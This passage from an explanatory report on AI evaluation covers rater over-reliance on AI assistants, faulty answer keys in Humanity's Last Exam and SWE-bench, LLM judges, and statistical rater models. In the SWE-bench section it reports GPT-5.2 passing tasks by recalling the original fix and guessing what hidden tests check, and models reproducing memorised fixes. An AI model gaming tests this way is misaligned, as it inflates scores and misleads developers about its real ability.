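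Jain and colleagues also counted the AI as wrong only when its final verdict was wrong. In those cases the AI may have found sound quotations but misread them, so raters who saw only the quotations would have had good evidence. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when the quotations themselves mislead, as a genuine quotation can if its writer retracts the claim in the next sentence.

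The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's explanation and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain over-reliance. With the bonus, raters who saw quotations were right 72.4% of the time, not significantly different from 68.9% for unaided raters.

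In a later round, when raters from the same pool had more experience, quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. Raters without help were right on 74.1% of these sentences, and showing the full output with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Developers who test an assistant on new raters may therefore need to test it again a few months later.

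Whether a verdict helps on average depends on how often the AI is right. If a is that share, g is what raters gain when the AI is right and l is what they lose when it is wrong, then

change in accuracy = a·g − (1 − a)·l

For the explanation and verdict, g is about 15 points and l is about 16. For quotations, g is 8 points and l is about −2.5, because raters did slightly better even when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same on other sentences, quotations would produce more accurate grades than the explanation and verdict only when the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. That may be why some other forms of help did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. On those sentences, however, the AI alone did better than raters with any form of help.

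### Sending doubtful sentences to people

This suggests giving people only the sentences where the AI's confidence is low, a method Jain and colleagues call confidence-based hybridization. For example, if 30 of the AI's 33 correctly formatted attempts label a sentence accurate, its confidence is 91% and its verdict stands. If only 19 do, its confidence is 58% and human raters decide by majority vote.

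The published percentages are enough to reconstruct roughly how many of the 1,918 sentences each arrangement got right.

| Sentences | AI alone | AI and unaided raters | AI and raters with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 with low confidence | 169 | 200 | 237 |
| 1,638 others, graded by the AI | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| Total right | 1,682 | 1,713 | 1,750 |
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 89.3% | 91.2% |

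The paper reports 91.3% for the last column, and the difference is due to rounding. The method works because people lose less accuracy than the AI does on sentences where the AI has low confidence. Unaided raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 low-confidence sentences their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

The additional improvement from quotations is less certain than it appears. The pool of raters given quotations included everyone from the earlier experiments, whereas the unaided raters had done the task before most of that practice. When Jain and colleagues later compared practised raters, hybridization reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported results, which tends to make a method look better than it is, although hybridization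 also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

A larger problem is that the AI can be confidently wrong. It made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 sentences that no person checked, so even perfect human raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. If an AI has learned a popular myth, it may repeat the myth in all 50 attempts and report 100% confidence. Routing by confidence sends people only the low-confidence verdicts, so a developer would also have to send them a random sample of confident verdicts to find these errors.

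### Raters who adopt the assistant's reading

An AI assistant can affect people's grades even if they don't follow it blindly. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers checked claims with an AI that gave a verdict and its level of certainty. Participants could open two source documents with a click, and some also saw an explanation. They named the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when an explanation was available, which suggests that explanations could lead to over-reliance by this route. Everyone saw the verdict, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged the documents without it.

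Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task with less clear answers. Crowdworkers read excerpts from community conversations and chose which themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided. Unaided groups chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested, while groups that saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

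Unaided groups found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while groups given GPT-4's text suggestions found 19. A researcher using the second set of labels would describe the community differently. The higher count doesn't prove that GPT-4 was wrong, because the themes are open to interpretation, and it may exist only because GPT-4 applied this theme more broadly than people did.

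Testing an AI assistant against labels from people who saw its suggestions is circular. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and unnecessary labels. The same labels scored 0.47 against those of unaided groups and 0.79 against those of groups that had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

An assistant can also correct an error that all the raters share. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience graded educational videos. One video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, and all twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge caught the mistake. However, the same AI overrated visual features, such as slide design, by an average of 0.67 points on a five-point scale, and raters who trusted it on biology would have had no obvious reason to doubt those scores.

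An assistant saves raters effort by doing some of the interpretation for them, so its misinterpretations can end up in the grade. It may not save time, though. Every form of help in Jain and colleagues' experiments slowed raters down, and raters took longer with quotations than with some of the forms that included a verdict, perhaps because they followed the links.

### Detecting errors that come from the assistant

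Overall accuracy can hide the harm from the AI's mistakes. Raters who saw the AI's explanation and verdict were 2.5 points more accurate on average than unaided raters, even though they did much worse on the items the AI got wrong. To detect this harm, a developer has to compare raters with and without help on the same items in the same period, and separate the items the AI got right from those it got wrong.

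That requires knowing when the assistant is wrong. A developer without correct answers can plant errors, as Dong and colleagues did by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They analysed 26 planted errors that a careful rater could verify from the video. On average, raters flagged 44% of these errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. Raters caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors, so a test that used only large errors would overstate how often raters catch mistakes.

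Dong and colleagues also recorded each rater's grade before showing the AI's, so we can see who moved towards a mistake. Raters seldom changed their grades, even when they disagreed with the AI. On the unaltered scores, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read those comments too. When the reference came from the raters' original grades alone, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. The study had no group that graded twice without help, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

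Raters' agreement with an AI assistant isn't enough to show that they over-rely on it. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sources supported the sentences that cited them. Their judgements matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked alone and 72% when they could see its label. The increase may reflect copying, or the different topics covered in the two conditions. But when an independent person rechecked 537 cases, that person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judges. A developer needs a judgement from someone who hasn't seen the label to tell whether raters are learning from the assistant or adopting its mistakes.

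Asking raters to grade before they see any help avoids this influence, but *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that they must then do a difficult task alone. The post recommends having experts decide which facts a good answer needs and using AI to find those facts in the answers. This would keep the AI from deciding what matters. The AI could still misread an answer and report that a fact is missing, so someone would have to check a sample of its results by hand.

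## Faulty answer keys and tests: correct work marked wrong

An answer key is the set of stored answers or tests that developers mark AI outputs against. If the person who wrote the key misunderstood a question, the mistake affects how every model's answer to that question is marked. Running the test again doesn't help, because the error is the same each time.

Wrong answer keys also lower scores more as models improve, because a wrong key removes a mark only when the model's answer is correct. A model that answers every question correctly loses one mark for every wrong key.

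### An exam made of questions that models failed

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because leading models had nearly mastered existing tests. Specialists submitted questions, each with a short answer and an explanation (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The organizers gave every question to several leading models and kept it only if the models failed, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Scale AI reports that of more than 70,000 trial questions, 13,000 went to human experts for review and 3,000 made it into the first public release.

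The experts reviewed the questions in two rounds and did not have to verify an answer's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. The limit was practical for 13,000 questions, but a question that takes one specialist days to devise may take another hours to check. The exam therefore relied largely on question writers to get the hardest answers right.

Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, traces the exam's errors to the rule that questions advanced only if models failed them. When the key is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked wrong, so the question appears to be one that models can't solve. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 40 have wrong keys. If models solve 800 of the 960 sound questions, the other 160 pass the filter along with all 40 faulty ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 4% to 20% before human review. These numbers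 are invented, but the real filter was about as selective, passing roughly 19% of the trial questions. Better models make the problem worse, because if they solved 900 of the sound questions, 40% of the remaining questions would have wrong keys.

### The chemistry and biology audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos, FutureHouse used Crow, its AI agent for searching scientific papers, and independent experts. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the stored answers and supported about 50%. Whether the other 20% were correct depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers* puts the first figure at about 29% and reports that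 FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson, an artificial element that physicists have made only a few atoms at a time, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. Oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the noble gases, but theorists predict it would be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, so it may be neither noble nor a gas. A chemist who answers radon, which at least occurs naturally, gets no credit. Even if the question's author could defend it as a trick question, a candidate who misses the trick isn't necessarily wrong about chemistry.

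The audit doesn't give an error rate for the whole exam. About 93 questions (29% of 321) are less than 4% of the exam's current 2,500. The largest part of the exam is mathematics, where an auditor usually has to solve the problem to find an error. Published papers can also be wrong or out of date, so a contradiction between a paper and an answer key is a strong reason to recheck the key but doesn't prove the key wrong.

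The makers, Phan and colleagues, had already run a bug bounty inviting the public to report errors. They responded with their own estimates and now give an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. On a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement.

| Estimate | Questions covered | Share in doubt |
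|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, answers contradicted by published research | Text-only chemistry and biology | About 29% |
| Exam's makers, expert disagreement | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% |
| Exam's makers, one dissenter is enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% |
| Exam's makers, expert disagreement | Whole public set | 15.4% |

The 18% and 25% figures differ because experts make mistakes too. Suppose a key is right and three experts each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. At least one will object 27% of the time, but a majority will object only 3% of the time. Counting every objection therefore puts many good keys in doubt, though requiring a majority can leave bad keys undetected if the experts share the author's false belief.

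### What wrong keys do to a score

If a share e of the keys is wrong and a model answers a share a of the questions truthfully, its score is about

score = a(1 − e)

If 10% of correct answers are marked wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that is right half the time scores 45%. The perfect model loses 10 points and the other loses 5, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 45.

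The formula assumes that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If it does so on a share m of the badly keyed questions, and a now refers only to the sound ones, then

score = a(1 − e) + me

A model that makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key can then score higher than a model that makes none. In the table, 10% of the keys are again wrong.

| Model | Right on sound questions (a) | Repeats the key's mistake (m) | Score |
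|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Very good | 95% | 0% | 85.5% |
| Very good, shares the key's mistakes | 95% | 80% | 93.5% |

A model can end up in the last row because it learned the same textbook error as the question's author, or because it saw the key during training. HLE started out with some protection against the first problem because its makers had removed questions on which 2024 models matched the key, including any where both had the same error. They didn't filter the questions against later models.

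A model's true accuracy differs from its score by at most the share of questions with wrong keys, however often it matches those keys. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools. If the disputed keys, which make up 15.4% of the total, were all wrong, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 59% to 90%. If it also never matched a wrong key, it answered about 88% of the sound questions correctly (74.2 divided by 0.846).

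An expert who disagrees with a key may be wrong, so these figures are outer limits, but the possible effect of faulty keys has grown. In early 2025, when the best model scored 8%, the same correction would have added only about 1.5 points. By late 2026 it could add more than 13, which is larger than most differences between leading models. A score above about 85% on the original questions would mean either that the experts had rejected many good keys or that the model had matched bad ones.

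### Repairing the exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, independently checked and repaired the exam at Alibaba. Experts and AI models examined each question separately from its answer, since a correct answer is no use if the question is missing a condition. The team certified roughly 650 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised and certified about 1,150 more, and set aside 689 as uncertain. The seven models they tested scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the repaired exam.

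A question can need clearer wording and still have the right answer, so the large number of revisions doesn't mean that most of the original keys were wrong. The increase in scores is about what one would expect if many correct answers had been marked wrong, but part of it could come from using models to help check the answers. The revised keys may lean towards what models tend to say, which would raise the scores of any model that shares the checkers' mistakes.

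The exam's makers released their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, cleaned up with help from research communities. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on this set. That score isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2%, because the questions differ and Artificial Analysis gives the models no tools. Calculating true accuracy from it would also require an error rate for the new answer keys.

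HLE-Diamond scores can also be too low even when the answer keys are correct. Of the set's 1,000 questions, 272 include images. A model that can't read images gets only the text of those questions but is still graded on them. It could answer every question without an image correctly and still score little more than 73%.

A grader can misapply even a correct answer key. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated how it grades several tests, including HLE, and reported that overall scores rose slightly because the grading had become more robust. Apparently, some correct work had been losing marks even where the key was right. Model rankings stayed largely the same.

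### Programs that failed for using the wrong name

Programming benchmarks can also mark correct work wrong, because somebody has to write the tests that check whether a program works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a problem that a user reported and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix has to pass all of the tests, which come from the original programmer's change and which the model can't see.

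In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one. They looked for vague descriptions, tests that were too strict, and tests that failed for unrelated reasons, such as the installed version of Python. The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies used widely for the next year and a half.

The screening missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

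- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the solution that the task never mentioned. One task asked for a tool to read the type labels in a program, and the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`. A working solution that called the function something else failed at once.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original programmer had fixed three bugs together, and the tests covered all three.
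- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that were hard for o3, where one would expect unfair tests. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so in that case even a much better model could have scored only slightly higher.

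However, some models passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django, the software in question, had introduced a parameter with this name, and added it because hidden tests would probably check for it. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

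This is the m in the formula. A good programmer who has never seen the original fix cannot know about `edit_only`, while a model that remembers the fix passes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task test, slightly more than the top score had gained in the previous six months. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

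### The replacement had the same problem

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but it takes them from the history of existing projects in much the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also reviewed each one separately. The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

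The engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the AI's analysis, so they were less likely to adopt its verdict, but they knew the filter had flagged the task. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

Some of the faults helped models. When tests cover too little of the task, an incomplete fix can pass, as happened with the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. An overall score can therefore look about right even when the grades of individual programs are wrong, because unfair failures and undeserved passes cancel out.

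The top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes only the sound tasks can score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have done so because the tests were lenient, or because it guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the original code, but the score alone doesn't show which.

OpenAI attributes the faults to programmers writing tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. The original programmer who tested for `get_annotation` made no mistake, because the new code had a function with that name. The people who built the benchmark made the error when they used the test as a description of what the user wanted. Similarly, raters in the dress-code experiment correctly reported a short skirt, but a developer might wrongly read their reports as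 a judgment about the rule.

OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. That should help, since they could write the description and the tests together. But HLE's questions were also written to test models, and they still contained mistakes that a short review didn't catch.

### Judges that don't know the answer

When an answer is a sentence rather than a number or a program, developers often have an LLM judge compare it with the key. "Humanity's Last Exam" instructs its judge to consider only whether the two match and not to argue for any other answer. The judge therefore marks a correct answer wrong when the key is wrong, even if it could have recognized the error.

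Letting the judge overrule the key would often make the grades worse. When one key in ten is wrong, there are nine right keys for every wrong one, so overruling keys improves the grades only if the judge is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong key as a right one. Few judges could do that on questions chosen because models fail them. It makes more sense for the judge to report suspicious keys to a person and leave the grade alone until someone has checked.

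Without an answer key, a judge has to rely on what it knows. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues compared LLM judges with people who marked whether 1,200 answers from language models were correct. The questions came from existing collections and from a new, difficult set on business and finance. Judges graded much better on questions they could answer themselves. An average can hide this weakness. For example, if a judge can answer four in five questions, and agrees with people on 95% of the answers to those questions and 60% of the answers to the rest, its overall agreement is still 88%. The questions it can't answer are the hard ones, which developers most need for comparing strong models.

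Krumdick and colleagues varied the reference answer given to the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more closely when given good human-written references than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given AI-written ones. An AI-written reference may contain the same mistake the judge would have made without it. Lin's experiment with official answers to Taiwanese exam questions is consistent with these results.

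Some tasks have no official answer that settles the grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that an LLM's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models that sat the exam, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, got only 70 to 74 points on its multiple-choice section, where the committee expected more than 90%. These models are now old, and legal experts can also disagree about a written judgment. But a grader that would itself do poorly on the facts is less likely to notice when a candidate cites the wrong provision.

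Current tests still depend heavily on what the judge is given. In GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, Artificial Analysis has GPT-5.6 Luna grade each answer against one criterion at a time, without the document. This is much cheaper than having the judge read thousands of pages, and it works if the criteria are right. But if a criterion is based on a misreading of the document, the judge can't detect the error.

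Faulty criteria fail more correct answers when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. GDP.pdf scores its 100 tasks this way, using 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. If each criterion independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, a perfect answer would fail about 12% of the time. SWE-bench is similarly strict, so one unfair test is enough to fail a working program.

A judge without a reliable key can also accept wrong answers. If it accepts a share TPR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones (the true and false positive rates), a model that is right a share a of the time gets a score of

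a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 78%, while one that is right 40% of the time scores 54%. The stronger model's score is nearly accurate, but the weaker model's is 14 points too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimate of a model's accuracy, whereas most developers treat the judge's verdicts as the truth. It also allows the rates to differ between kinds of output, which matters because one pair of rates can't describe a judge that is reliable on questions it can answer and close to guessing on the others.

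## Summary ratings corrected with statistical models of raters

A developer who can't check every grade can still look for patterns in how each rater grades. If one rater scores everything two points lower than their colleagues, a statistical model can estimate that difference and remove it. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) applied such a model to ratings from an early OpenAI project that used RLHF to train language models to summarize text.

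Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 versions of language models, from human writers, and from a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article. When two raters scored the accuracy of the same summary, they gave the same score 68.5% of the time and differed by more than one point 22.6% of the time.

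### Separating harsh raters from bad summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, where examiners also differ in how harshly they mark. It relates a rater's choice between two neighbouring scores to four quantities:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives the score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score just below it. The left-hand side is therefore the logarithm of the odds in favour of the higher score.

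- θ (theta) is the quality of the summary.
- δ (delta) is how hard it is to score well on the criterion. It would be high for coverage if even good summaries tended to leave something out.
- ρ (rho) is the rater's severity. It is high for a harsh rater and negative for a lenient one.
- τ_k (tau) is the rater's own threshold for giving k instead of k−1. A rater whose thresholds are far apart gives middling scores to summaries of very different quality.

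Suppose a summary has a θ of 1, and δ and the threshold between 5 and 6 are both 0. When choosing between a 5 and a 6, a lenient rater with a ρ of −0.5 has log odds of 1.5 of giving the 6, and so gives it about 82% of the time. A severe rater with a ρ of 1 has log odds of 0 and gives the 6 half the time. The developer wants to know θ, which is the same in both cases.

The model can separate quality from severity only if the raters' work overlaps. If one rater grades only system A and another grades only system B, nobody can tell a harsh rater from a bad system.

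T5, which was trained on human-written news summaries, had the highest raw average among the language models. The best of the models trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the rankings because some systems had lenient raters and others had harsh ones.

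The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Most raters graded all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a generally harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. Such a large change in the rankings is hard to explain unless raters were harsher on some systems than on others, and the severity estimates did vary by system. But a rater who is harsh on only one system may think its summaries are worse, and correcting for that would remove part of the judgement the developer asked for.

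The researchers also fitted the model to each system separately because they couldn't get a joint version to work. Each fit measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters in that fit, so the quality scores of two systems aren't necessarily on the same scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, and the new ranking shouldn't be treated as more than that.

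### Severity is not misunderstanding

A severe rater may understand every summary perfectly and have high standards, while a misunderstanding often concerns only one output. If a rater wrongly believes that a summary has invented a quotation, that summary loses points, but the rater's estimated severity, ρ, hardly changes. The Rasch model has no term for a false belief about one summary, so it treats the low score as chance. If all fifteen raters hold the same false belief, the estimate of the summary's quality, θ, falls, and the summary is wrongly rated as bad.

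A misunderstanding of the whole task can look like severity or leniency, though. The rating instructions capped accuracy at 5 for any summary with even a small statement that wasn't in the source. A rater who overlooked this rule would give too many 6s and 7s for accuracy and appear lenient. The correction would undo part of the mistake, but because ρ applies to all four criteria, it would also lower the rater's coherence scores, which had nothing wrong with them.

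### Estimating error rates without an answer key

When grades are verdicts such as correct or incorrect, a model can estimate which mistakes each rater tends to make. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where different observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Toloka, the crowdsourcing platform, includes it in its software for combining workers' answers. Applied to AI outputs, it works like this:

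1. Guess the right verdict on each output, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates as if those guesses were right.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is correct.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method estimates separate error rates for correct and wrong outputs, so it can identify a rater who accepts nearly everything. In the following example, two non-experts and an expert have already graded enough outputs for the method to estimate their error rates.

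| Rater | Accepts a correct output | Accepts a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 90% | 60% |
| Expert | 90% | 10% |

Both non-experts might accept a new output that the expert rejects. The probability of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the output is correct and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.324 if it is wrong. The second number is four times the first, so if correct and wrong outputs are equally common, this output is 80% likely to be wrong, even though a majority vote would accept it.

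The multiplication is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once we know whether the output is correct. Suppose five of these non-experts accept an output and no expert sees it. Each acceptance is 1.5 times as likely for a correct output as for a wrong one (0.9 divided by 0.6). Five independent acceptances multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises the probability that the output is correct from 50% to 88%. But if all five are repeating a belief they got from the same source, their verdicts carry no more information than one verdict, and the probability is only 60%.

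A shared error can also distort the estimated error rates. Suppose four non-experts and an expert grade 100 outputs, 50 correct and 50 wrong. Twenty of the wrong outputs repeat a myth that all four non-experts believe. The non-experts accept those 20 and grade the rest correctly, while the expert grades all 100 correctly. The majority therefore accepts 70 outputs, 20 of which the expert rejects. From this, the method estimates that the non-experts make no errors and that the expert wrongly rejects 29% of correct outputs. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because four apparently perfect raters will always outweigh the expert.

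A developer could prevent this by having specialists check some of the outputs that repeat the myth and entering their verdicts as known answers, but the developer would first have to suspect the myth. The estimated rates also don't explain why a rater accepts a wrong output, which a belief model is meant to describe.

### Panels of LLM judges

LLM judges are a hard case for this method because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

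To measure how much the nine judges repeated one another, Kohli calculated an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. If φ stayed the same, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

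The Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of the pairs, slightly fewer than the 72.0% for a plain majority vote. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy gave only 72.2%. On another of Kohli's datasets, Dawid-Skene did slightly better than the majority vote, at 89.5% compared to 88.7%. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

Some of these "errors" are debatable, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and a model that disagrees with a narrow majority of people may have chosen a reasonable reading. But Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot replies with fixed answers, and the nine judges together were worth about 2.0 votes there. Dawid-Skene and the majority vote both scored 92.7%. The best single judge scored 95.5%, but a developer needs correct answers to identify that judge.

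Newer judges still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 mistakes that one grading model had made on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Three LLM judges repeated that model's wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. On a smaller set of mistakes that the first model had made confidently, they repeated its answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected by chance.

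Some researchers prefer majority voting, which is simpler. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) presents a protocol that labels text by majority vote among eleven LLMs. It cites studies in which majority voting outperformed Dawid-Skene for groups of 10 to 20 fairly accurate raters. Majority voting is a reasonable choice when the two methods perform about equally well.

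### Asking raters what others will answer

When only a minority of people know the correct answer to a question, they often also know that most people don't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to find correct answers that lose the vote. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer, and the "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

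Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is far better known. RetailWire reports that only a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Dawid-Skene would also give the wrong answer if these students had answered no other questions, because it would have no other answers from which to estimate each student's reliability.

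To see why the rule can work, suppose everyone knows that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 67% would say yes even if it weren't. (These figures are invented, apart from the two-thirds who were wrong.) Nobody is certain whether it is the capital, so each person predicts that somewhere between 67% and 95% will say yes. Someone who says yes and is 70% sure predicts 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 67, or about 87%. Someone who says no and is 80% sure predicts about 73%. The average prediction is 82%, but only 67% say yes. "No" gets 33% of the votes instead of the predicted 18%, so the rule selects it.

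The same reasoning applies whenever the claim is false. The actual share of yes answers is then at the bottom of the range of predictions, so the average prediction must be higher. This holds even when the majority is wrong and confident. However, people must be more likely to say yes when the claim is true, and they need a realistic idea of how the votes would split in each case. MIT News reports that the rule made 22.2% fewer errors in the researchers' tests than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence.

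The rule fails if people misjudge how others will answer. If 10% of a group believe the Moon landings were faked, but the group predicts on average that only 5% will say so, "faked" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it. The rule also can't find the truth if nobody in the group has any information about it.

A developer could use the rule when a popular myth might distort grades. For example, raters could say whether a study cited in a chatbot's answer exists and estimate how many other raters will say that it does. Someone who has searched for the study and found nothing will expect others to be fooled. Prelec and colleagues also suggest using the rule for judgments such as artistic merit. But when raters choose between two poems, a minority taste could win just because other raters underestimated how common it was, even if those who share it are no better informed.

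Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted the rule to panels of LLMs in *Beyond Majority Voting*. As predictions, they used how often one model gives a certain answer when another does, calculated from the models' answers to many questions, rather than asking the models to predict. This version did worse than majority voting. In a simulation with four judges that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, it chose correctly between two answers 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the majority.

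Ai and colleagues say that LLMs have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in people, but Kohli's evidence makes that doubtful. Ai and colleagues' simulation and main proof also assume that the judges' errors are independent, which excludes the situation for which Prelec and colleagues designed the rule. A frequency calculated over many questions can't show that a model predicts the others will get a particular question wrong. The result is a good reason not to use this version, but it doesn't show what would happen if human raters made real predictions about AI outputs.

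The researchers then reversed the rule, calculating the predictions as if each model had given a different answer. On UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences between chatbot replies, the reversed rule matched the recorded preference 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for majority voting. Estimating each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and weighting the votes accordingly matched it 73.7% of the time.

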